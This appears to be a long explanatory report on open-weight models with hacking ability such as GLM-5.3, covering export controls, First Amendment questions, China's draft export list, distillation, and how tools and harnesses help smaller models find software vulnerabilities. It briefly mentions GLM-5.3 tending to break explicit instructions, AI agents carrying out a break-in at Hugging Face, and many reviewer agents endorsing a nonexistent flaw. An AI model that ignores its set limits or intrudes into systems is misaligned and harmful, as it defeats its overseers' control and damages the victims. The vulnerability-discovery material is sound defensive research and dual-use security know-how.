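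Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large model during an emergency. Most hospitals don't, so they would benefit from open weights mainly through the security companies and software makers that serve them.

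Private hosting protects other confidential material as well as code. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions logs and vulnerability reports that organisations cannot easily share outside their internal systems. A list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's software, for example, would be valuable to a thief. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that defenders can rehearse attacks with the same tools that criminals can download. Z.ai helped write the framework and has an interest in this argument, but the framework also describes the risks frankly.

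Running GLM-5.3 privately takes far more memory than an ordinary desktop computer has. The model has 700 billion parameters according to eWeek and 320 billion according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 700 or 320 gigabytes. A small company would probably rent a server or use a hosted version, which is cheaper than buying the hardware but less private. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

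In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the AI security company AISLE, argues that security teams take access to a handful of AI providers for granted and should treat this dependence as a risk. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 would keep working if there were another export order like the one in June, or if Z.ai closed. But its owner would still depend on Z.ai for a newer model, and the Chinese government has considered limiting open releases.

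Baloo also thinks restrictions widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. A large company that loses access to a model can assign more people to the work, while a small public body may have nobody to spare. Small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so their difficulties affect others too. AISLE sells AI security products and would suffer from tighter limits on models, but she accepts that open weights help attackers as well as defenders, and that restrictions can slow the spread of offensive skills.

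In the largest reported defensive use of GLM-5.3, Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of these were of medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. The vulnerabilities included flaws in operating systems and browser engines. Like the early totals from Project Glasswing, these figures count vulnerabilities found, whether or not they have been fixed.

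Z.ai launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, alongside the model and offered free scans to open-source maintainers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for hidden flaws. A free scan may be more useful to a maintainer with no budget than a model that needs an expensive server. But Z.ai learns about any flaw a hosted scan finds before it is fixed, and a maintainer who worries about this would have to run the model privately.

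Defenders who run the model privately also have to do work that a provider would otherwise do. They must control who uses it, keep logs, watch for misuse by their own staff and install any improved version themselves. Supervision matters more because GLM-5.3 tends to break explicit instructions. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys limits before giving it wider access.

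### Have attackers used open-weight models?

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. Before the release, in June, Axios reported that most of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use were not very good. The July break-in at Hugging Face did real harm, but the agents responsible ran on OpenAI's closed models.

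In ChinaTalk, Saxe argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because they have used it to remove large numbers of bugs. This is compatible with his earlier warning about GLM-5.2, because that warning concerned only what criminals could do.

Lambert's point is weaker because it is hard to see how attackers use open-weight models. The AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Saxe cites as precedents are known because Anthropic detected them on its own service and published reports. A gang that ran GLM-5.3 on its own machines would leave no such record with a provider. Investigators might find an exploit without learning whether a model wrote it, or which one. Even if criminals used open-weight and closed models equally, far more of the documented cases would involve closed ones.

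A month is also a short time, because criminals have to learn to use a new model and companies often discover an intrusion long after it happens. Tse and colleagues expect the cost of running the largest models to limit misuse mainly to well-resourced attackers. That limit may not last, since a cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, followed in September, and the Firefox researchers didn't need their own hardware. But if attackers rent the model instead of running it themselves, the provider might notice the misuse, which could be one reason criminals have been slow to use it.

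The experiments show that attackers could use GLM-5.3 to break into some simulated networks and to exploit Firefox before a fix arrives. They don't show how many attackers have the patience to do so, or whether they would rather keep using stolen passwords and old flaws that still work. A rise in attacks during the patch gap would be useful evidence, because investigators can compare the dates of an attack and the public fix without knowing which model the attacker used. If such attacks remain rare through several months of easy access to GLM-5.3 and its successors, Lambert's argument will be much stronger than it was in October.

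## Can the law stop model weights from being exported or published?

Z.ai needed no American permission to publish GLM-5.3, and no government could have recalled the copies a day later. A law against publishing weights has to take effect before the upload, and it binds only developers within a government's reach. In the United States, such a law would conflict with a long-standing exemption for published information, and possibly with the First Amendment.

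### The exemption for published information

Under section 734.7 of the American export regulations, software posted on a public website generally counts as published and so falls outside the rules. An American company may need a licence to send a closed model's weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, but it can post the same file publicly on Hugging Face without one, and the laboratory can then download it.

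The exemption lets scientists publish papers and teach without asking the government first. Requiring a licence for something foreigners can already read would also achieve little.

The Commerce Department can make exceptions. In the 1990s it treated posting strong encryption software on the internet as an export, even when the author gave it away. It relaxed the rule in 2000, after programmers challenged it in court and companies complained about losing sales to foreign rivals.

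The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model that uses a trillion parameters on every token would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens.

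The rule exempted open-weight models because Commerce judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source AI development outside export control. The exemption mattered less then than it would now. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, took only about 4 × 10^25 operations to train.

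In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it in November 2026. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June, it therefore used a letter to one company instead of a general rule on weights.

### Where a government could still act

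Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could act on developers before they publish, on the chips and cloud services they use for training, on the sites that distribute the weights, or through its own purchasing.

A requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights would bind developers in the country that imposed it. It is the most direct option, because refusing a licence would keep the weights from everyone. But an article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but says developers of open models should reduce risks before release, as developers of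 closed models should.

A developer could try to escape a licence requirement by moving abroad. The Chinese AI-agent start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was off. China could still stop the sale after Manus had moved, but doing so took months. The same delay would have made the prohibition useless if Manus had published a model's weights instead.

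Controls on computing power bind chip sellers and data centres, so they can slow a foreign developer that no American licence requirement would reach. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

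The rule responds to companies getting round the chip controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, found that Chinese companies were doing this through cloud services. The Commerce Department had earlier proposed making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models, but the proposal never took effect.

Chinese companies could still hide behind intermediaries or spread their work across several data centres so that none supplies a "significant" amount. The rule requires suppliers to investigate indirect ownership, but they may not find a well-hidden owner. Smuggling is another route. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk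 of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Even well-enforced chip controls work slowly, and they do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. They may also do less to stop developers from improving an existing model than from training a new one. GLM-5.3, for example, did not need a new base model.

Regulating hosting sites is attractive because a government can deal with a few large companies instead of millions of users. In September, Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, described reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also reportedly considering putting the Chinese AI company Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230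 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but would not in itself stop an American from downloading Kimi. Stopping downloads may not have been the aim, since Uren wrote in July that the purpose of listing Chinese companies was to protect investment in American frontier models. Liability for hosting open-weight models would have a more direct effect, since many businesses use them through an American service. But a criminal would need only one working link to a foreign site, or a copy from someone who already had the file.

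Finally, a government can refuse to buy products that contain certain models and require its contractors to do the same. Congress used this approach in 2018 against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A supplier could evade such a ban by adapting a prohibited model and selling it under a new name. The ban might protect the government from hidden faults in a foreign model, but it would not keep the model from attackers.

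### Are weights speech?

An American ban on publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

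The closest precedents come from the dispute over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that required a licence for some of the encryption programs he wanted to post on a website. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights resemble source code in some ways. Researchers publish them so that others can study how a model works, and developers make many choices that determine what they contain. But programmers write source code for other people to read, while training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so a court could decide that weights are more like a machine than a piece of writing.

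Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could make the same argument about a model that writes exploits. The comparison is imperfect because the DVD program had one main function, while a ban on a general-purpose model would also stop people from using it for translation, teaching and legitimate security work.

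In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out what a fair licensing system needs. The censor had to decide quickly, a court had to be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government had to prove that the film was unprotected. A licensing office for weights that followed these rules could refuse a release after testing showed serious danger, but it could not leave an application unanswered for a year. The June order would be a poor model because it gave no factual reasons and took effect at once.

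These protections would slow the process and open the government's evidence to challenge. That is a drawback if a model is dangerous, though a developer can hold back an unpublished file for a few weeks without harming the public. The protections matter more if officials misjudge a model or want to punish a company they dislike.

### Banning the use of foreign models

Since the United States cannot require a licence to publish models in China, it might instead ban Americans from using Chinese models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

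Lawmakers would first have to define a foreign model. An American company could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, train it on American medical records and publish the result under its own name. The new model might differ from the original in every parameter and still get most of its ability from Moonshot's training. If the definition excludes such models, anyone can avoid the ban with a little extra training. If it includes them, users need a reliable history of every model, and many model files don't come with one.

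Enforcement is harder still. Officials could inspect cloud providers and large companies, but to find a model on a private server, they would have to search the machine or rely on an informant. Companies with lawyers and auditors, including many defenders, would be the most likely to obey.

The ban would also disrupt a lot of ordinary work. According to Just Security, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. Lawfare put Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of July usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Neither figure covers companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they suggest that many developers would have to replace a model they rely on.

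This also raises a constitutional problem. Moonshot has no First Amendment right to publish in China, but Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. Whether that right extends to model weights again depends on whether weights are speech.

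The consultant Brian Williamson argues in an opinion article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders worse off than attackers. A ban on use fits that description better than most restrictions, because it depends on users' willingness to obey the law. A ban on publication does not depend on attackers' compliance, so China's decision about whether its own developers can publish weights matters more.

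### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026), 23 of them are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. Exporters need a licence to send restricted technologies abroad and may not export prohibited ones at all.

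The thresholds are in an annex. 荣 reports that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its ability ranks in the global top ten

The first test uses the same number as the withdrawn American rule. The parameter test can cover models that the computing test misses, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations on 40 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the computing limit. GLM-5.3 has well under 2 trillion parameters by any published count, so it would probably have to qualify through its ranking or its training compute. A ranking test adjusts as models improve, but a developer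 may not know in advance whether its model will make the top ten, or who will do the ranking.

央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) describes two entries that deal directly with cyber work. China would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. A ministry spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

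It is unclear how these entries apply to a general model that can also write exploits. If officials treated GLM-5.3 as a tool for generating malicious code, its developer could not export it at all. If they applied the prohibition only to specialised systems, it would not cover the open-weight models most capable of hacking. The proposal does not name GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

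The draft also covers some agents. 荣 reports that one test is whether an agent can break a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them, and another is whether it can choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools. These tests could apply to some harnesses as well as models, so an advanced hacking harness might need a licence even if it ran on a model that anyone could download.

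China's draft draws the line between a service and a technology transfer differently from the American order in June. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft would therefore regulate the movement of weights but not the kind of access that the June order cut off.

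The draft would favour open releases. It excludes technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open-source releases of AI technology, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed. 荣 notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed 2 trillion parameters, but says the rules would not really restrict their open versions. ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit and would not qualify for the exclusion, because its weights are closed.

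Only a registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until a revised list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Companies must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the export. The announcement describes no approval step. An open licence presumably counts as licensing the technology for use abroad, though the registration form seems designed for a sale to a known customer rather than a file anyone can download.

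At least two companies got through the system quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The account also said companies could carry on selling "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

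This explains how Moonshot could publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. It had promised to publish them on 4 November, during the comment period, which closed on 15 November, so the proposed licence requirement did not yet apply. Moonshot could have registered, as DeepSeek and MiniMax had, and registration continues until the revised list comes into force. Under the draft, Moonshot could still publish a similar model after the final list took effect, as long as officials did not apply the prohibition on malicious code to it.

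Announcement No. 48 nevertheless gives Beijing more control than it had in the summer. The ministry can now learn of an important release before it happens. If it later decides a model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away, it could end automatic licensing for open releases without designing a new system.

### Distillation

A ban on exporting or publishing weights does not stop distillation, which does not require a copy of the weights. The developer of a weaker model writes many prompts, collects a stronger model's answers, removes the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text.

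Having the weights makes distillation more effective. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the stronger model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the student can be trained to match all three, instead of learning only the token that appears in the answer. Someone who uses a closed model through its developer's service usually sees only the written answer. The developer can also close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but nobody can cut off a person who is distilling from a downloaded model in this way.

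The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

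An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, better account checks at American companies could lengthen the capability lag considerably. If distillation is only one factor, the checks would delay Chinese developers somewhat but not stop them from catching up.

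Distillation may not explain most of the progress in cyber ability. A closed model's safeguards block many requests for exploits, so anyone distilling it would collect few examples of the most dangerous work. Kimi K3's strong general scores and weak cyber scores in July are consistent with this. Z.ai's account of how it trained GLM-5.3 also supports this view, though a company accused of copying would have reason to emphasise its own work. Distillation could still help indirectly by teaching a model to write code and plan long tasks, skills it can then apply to hacking.

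Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. Such controls might punish the Chinese companies, but they would not remove any capabilities their models had already gained from it.

### Who else would publish?

A ban on publishing weights keeps an ability from the public only if no other developer publishes a comparable model, because a single release makes the ability public.

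Suppose a new closed model appears, and four developers would each publish a model that matches it if nothing stopped them. Two Chinese companies would publish after five and six months, an American company after eight, and a European one after fourteen. An American ban on publication would add no delay. If China stopped only the faster of its two companies, that would add one month. If both governments stopped all three of their companies, the delay would grow from five months to fourteen. Most of the benefit comes from stopping the last of the developers near the frontier, so a partial agreement can achieve almost nothing.

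The world is far from meeting this condition. EconoTimes reports that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the American frontier on CAISI's combined cyber benchmarks. Moonshot published a stronger model within about ten weeks of GLM-5.3's release. Under Beijing's draft, open release is one of the easiest ways to export a restricted model. American developers also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. The industry letter shows that some of the largest American technology companies would resist a broad ban.

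A joint restriction is still possible. The US and Chinese governments have both considered limits on open-weight models, and the Chinese ministry's spokesperson said that China wanted to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI technology. But the US would be acting partly to protect its companies' lead, while China would be trying to keep valuable technology and companies from leaving. Chinese developers also gain users abroad by giving models away, and they would lose those users if they stopped before their competitors did.

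An agreement between the United States and China would still require someone to check that companies were not leaking weights, and other countries would have to join or lack the computing power to catch up. Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads when developers in many countries share and adapt open models. The extra time alone could help defenders, since nine more months in the example would give most users time to install a patch.

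## How do tools help a smaller model find vulnerabilities?

China's draft export rules would restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, is about 65 times smaller, so a size limit like that would not cover it.

A small model working alone has trouble with long code and often stops its review early. It also reports flaws that aren't there, and may miss a flaw on one run that it found on the previous one. Tools can make up for some of these weaknesses, but most tools also introduce a new way to miss flaws.

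### Choosing where to look

More code makes a flaw harder to find, even for a strong model. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, on Linux file-sharing code that contained a known flaw. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given a narrow selection of the code, but in only 1 of 100 when given about 12,000 lines.

Static analysis can make the selection automatically. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a harness at IBM that turns past security fixes into 1,033 rules. Each rule names a function call that has caused trouble before and the condition that makes it dangerous. A parser that uses no AI lists every such call in a new program, and simple filters discard the obviously safe ones. Across 15 programs, the filters cut the list from about 745,000 calls to 293,000. The model then checks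 whether each remaining call breaks its rule. In the photograph library described earlier, a rule might pick out each call that reserves memory, and the model would check whether the size could have overflowed.

A small model handled questions this narrow well. Across 8,115 places in the image library Pillow, GPT-5 mini averaged 134 suspected flaws per run and cost $161, while GPT-5.5 reported 127 and cost about $900. One GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, about the same as the overlap between two GPT-5 mini runs.

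But Wu and colleagues did not test these suspected flaws by running Pillow, so similar totals do not prove similar accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight flaws in the same places. It may have missed most of the real flaws or rejected most of the false ones, and we can't tell which from the totals.

Narrowing the search also loses real flaws. The version of Pillow in this test contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five reached the model. The parser never listed 14 of them, eight because no rule covered that type of flaw, and the filters removed two more. A frontier model in the same harness would also have missed these 16, because it would never have seen the code. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source harnesses and found that all of them had steps that can drop real flaws, often with no sign of it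 in the final report.

Rules that check single calls also miss flaws that develop over several steps. For example, an encryption library might reuse a number that it should use only once, but each use looks correct on its own.

### Following untrusted input

A dangerous line of code matters only if an attacker can get data to it. A call graph, which shows how functions call one another, helps a model work out whether an attacker can.

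Suppose two parts of the photograph library call the function with the faulty multiplication. The main decoder first rejects any picture wider than 20,000 pixels, but the thumbnail code does not. A model that reads only the multiplication can't tell whether a huge picture could reach it, and one that also reads the main decoder may wrongly conclude that the library is safe. The call graph lists both callers, so the harness can show the model a path from an uploaded file, through the thumbnail code, to the multiplication.

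Early tests left out this kind of information. They gave language models one function at a time, and the models did little better than guessing. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models with the surrounding context, found that they beat the random baseline, and concluded that the earlier tests had underestimated the models.

The model and the static analyser can also swap roles, so that the analyser makes the final judgement. A precise analyser can calculate every value a number could take and check whether any of them causes an overflow, but a whole Linux driver may be too much for it to analyse. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a language model instead writes a small test setup containing the context a warning depends on, and the analyser decides whether the error can occur. The model still has to choose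 the right context, because the analyser could raise a false alarm if the setup left out an earlier check.

### Running the model again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same scan can give different results each time. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each of its models three times on the same tasks, and none was fully consistent.

Repetition can take advantage of this. If one run finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, it misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

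1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2, four runs have a 59% chance of finding the flaw and ten runs have an 89% chance. At o3's success rate of 8% on the narrow selection of code, nine runs give a better than even chance. At 1%, it takes 69 runs, so choosing the right code saved about 60 runs.

The formula is usually too optimistic because runs are not independent. They share the same model, instructions and code, so a second run is likely to miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding each of half the flaws in a program and no chance of finding the others. Its average success rate is 20%, as before, but four runs find only 44% of the flaws, and no number of runs will find more than half.

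Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran GPT-5 mini on Pillow ten times. Across the ten runs, the model reported 243 different places, 56 of them in every run and 55 in only one. An average run reported 55% of the total. If every place had had the same 55% chance of being reported in each run, three runs would have covered 91% of the places, but they covered 76%. When the model judged several places together and changed its verdict on one, it also tended to change its verdicts on the others.

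Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a secure function 10% of the time, four independent runs will flag it at least once 34% of the time. A harness can limit this by prioritising reports that recur. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the reference flaws that models found appeared in all five identical scans, compared with 14% of their other reports. The reference list came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of the other reports may have been real. A harness that discards everything reported only once will lose the difficult flaws that repeated runs are meant to catch.

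### Adding a different model

A second model helps if it can find flaws the first can't. In the example above, suppose the second model has a 40% chance per run of finding each flaw in the half that the first always misses. Two runs of each model would find 64% of all the flaws, compared with 44% for four runs of the first.

Real models overlap more than this, but *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated runs of one model were correlated and that a mix of models did better. Running several small models may therefore be a better use of a fixed budget than running the best of them many times.

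### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose that 1 function in 1,000 is flawed, and a model catches 95% of flawed functions but wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a program with 100,000 functions:

- 100 functions are flawed, and the model flags 95 of them
- 99,900 functions are sound, and the model flags 9,990 of them

Only 95 of the 10,085 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. Catching every flaw would barely change that share. The user needs fewer false alarms, which could come from a better model or a later check.

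False warnings were a problem before language models. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that traditional tools often gave far more warnings than model-based ones on real projects, and that most of the traditional tools' warnings were false. The model-based tools still had high rates of false warnings.

A second model can review each report before a person sees it. If the reviewer keeps 90% of the real reports in the example and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 8% of the remaining reports are real. Adding another reviewer with the same accuracy would raise this to about 43%, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

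Reviewers often make the same mistakes, because a convincing report can mislead all of them. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a report can bias the model judging it. In the worst case that *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes, more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against the finding.

A reviewer from another model family may avoid some mistakes that models in the same family share, but it adds its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributed 9.4% of the false alarms in such reviews to the reviewer's background knowledge. Most often, the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. The study classified these errors by keyword without checking the classifications, so the percentage is approximate.

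### Running the program

The model can write a proof of concept, and running it can show whether a suspected bug is real when reviewers can't tell. Memory errors don't always cause a visible crash, so testers often build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report an illegal memory access as soon as it happens. For the photograph library, a malformed picture that triggers the sanitizer is much stronger evidence of an overflow than a model's explanation of it.

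Mozilla tried using older models such as GPT-4 to find flaws in Firefox's code, but they raised too many false alarms for this to work on a large scale. Its later harness could write and run tests, which let it dismiss reported flaws it could not reproduce. Pesoli and colleagues argue that evidence from a running program also reduces the time people need to check a report.

Testing removes many reports. Wu and colleagues tested 2,125 suspected flaws in 14 programs and got some evidence from the running program for 644, or 30%. They rejected 1,099 as harmless or impossible to exploit. For the other 382, they had an argument that the dangerous code was reachable but no evidence from the running program. Only 62 met their strictest standard for a confirmed exploit.

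Many serious flaws never cause a crash. A program can keep running normally while it shows one customer another customer's invoice, or while an attacker gets it to run an extra command or open the wrong file. To catch these flaws, a test has to define what should not happen, for example by planting a secret file and checking whether an outsider can read it. A person or model has to think of that test first. A test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety if the test harness couldn't build the program properly or reproduce the conditions that the flaw needs.

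### 24 configurations on one codebase

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) directly tested how much tools help different models. Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned a production program of about 150 TypeScript files that passes requests to AI models. The code was public, but its vulnerabilities had not been published, so the models could not have learned the answers from existing reports.

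Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 configurations, each a model paired with the agent software that ran it, and ran each one twice. The harness, an open-source scanner called DeepSec, first used simple patterns to choose files. The model investigated those files and then reviewed its own reports in a separate session. They merged reports with the same underlying cause, had a model from another family review new findings, and required a working reproduction before accepting a finding.

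This left 265 confirmed root causes of security vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 (60%) over its two runs. Thirty-eight root causes (14%) each appeared in only one model's results. The 265 do not include any flaws that every model missed, and counting those would lower both percentages.

Size and price did not reliably predict performance. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, found an average of 96 flaws per run, more than GPT-5.5's 86.5. Gemma, which is slightly larger than Qwen, found only 21. A defender with limited hardware might gain more from switching to a better small model than from adding tools to a weak one. But Qwen and GPT-5.5 ran in different agent software, so the software may explain some of the difference in their results.

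Reviewing their own work was useful, but the models discarded many real findings. In an audit of 12 models, later checks found that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models had rejected were correct. Many of these duplicated findings that the same model had kept. Not counting duplicates, self-review lost about 10% of the confirmed findings. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its real findings, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%.

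### Did the weaker models catch up?

Galea Curmi and Wilde used four models to study the harness more closely. They compared a minimal prompt, which asked in a few sentences for security flaws, with an engineered prompt plus a call graph. The engineered prompt described many types of flaw and explained how to rule out false alarms. CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, produced the call graph and hints about where untrusted data enters and where it could do harm.

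They weighted each finding by severity, from two points for low to five for critical:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph | Increase | Share of GPT-5.5's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 54 | 100.5 | 86% | 18% → 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 160.5 | 36% | 39% → 52% |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309 | 20% | 85% → 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | 2% | – |

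Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model, caught up with GPT-5.5. Gemma improved most in percentage terms but still scored less than a third as much as GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.1 scored only about half as much. The severity weights make little difference to these results, but the severities themselves are uncertain because models assigned them, and maintainers' feedback suggested that they were usually too high.

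The weaker models' reports did not become more reliable. The share of false or unresolved reports stayed at about a third for Gemma and 18% for Composer, and rose from 13% to 29% for GLM. It fell from 10% to 5% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, although the same help did not help it find more flaws.

### Was it the prompt or the call graph?

The comparison above changed the prompt and the context together. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the engineered prompt alone and with several kinds of added context. These are the average numbers of confirmed security flaws per run, without severity weights:

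| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Composer-2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80.0 | 72.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 86.5 | 91.5 | 71.5 | 21.0 |
| Engineered prompt, plus: | | | | |
| CodeQL call graph and hints | 80.0 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 |
| Trailmark call graph and hints | 91.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| Small call graph and a tool to query it | 77.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
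| Hints only | 86.0 | 67.0 | 35.5 | 18.0 |
| Documentation and settings | 84.0 | 69.0 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| Trailmark graph, hints, documentation and settings | 83.5 | 77.5 | 32.0 | 22.5 |

The engineered prompt alone improved every model and brought GLM to 83% of GPT-5.5's total. Adding the CodeQL call graph helped only Gemma. For Composer and GLM, every kind of added context gave a lower total than the prompt alone.

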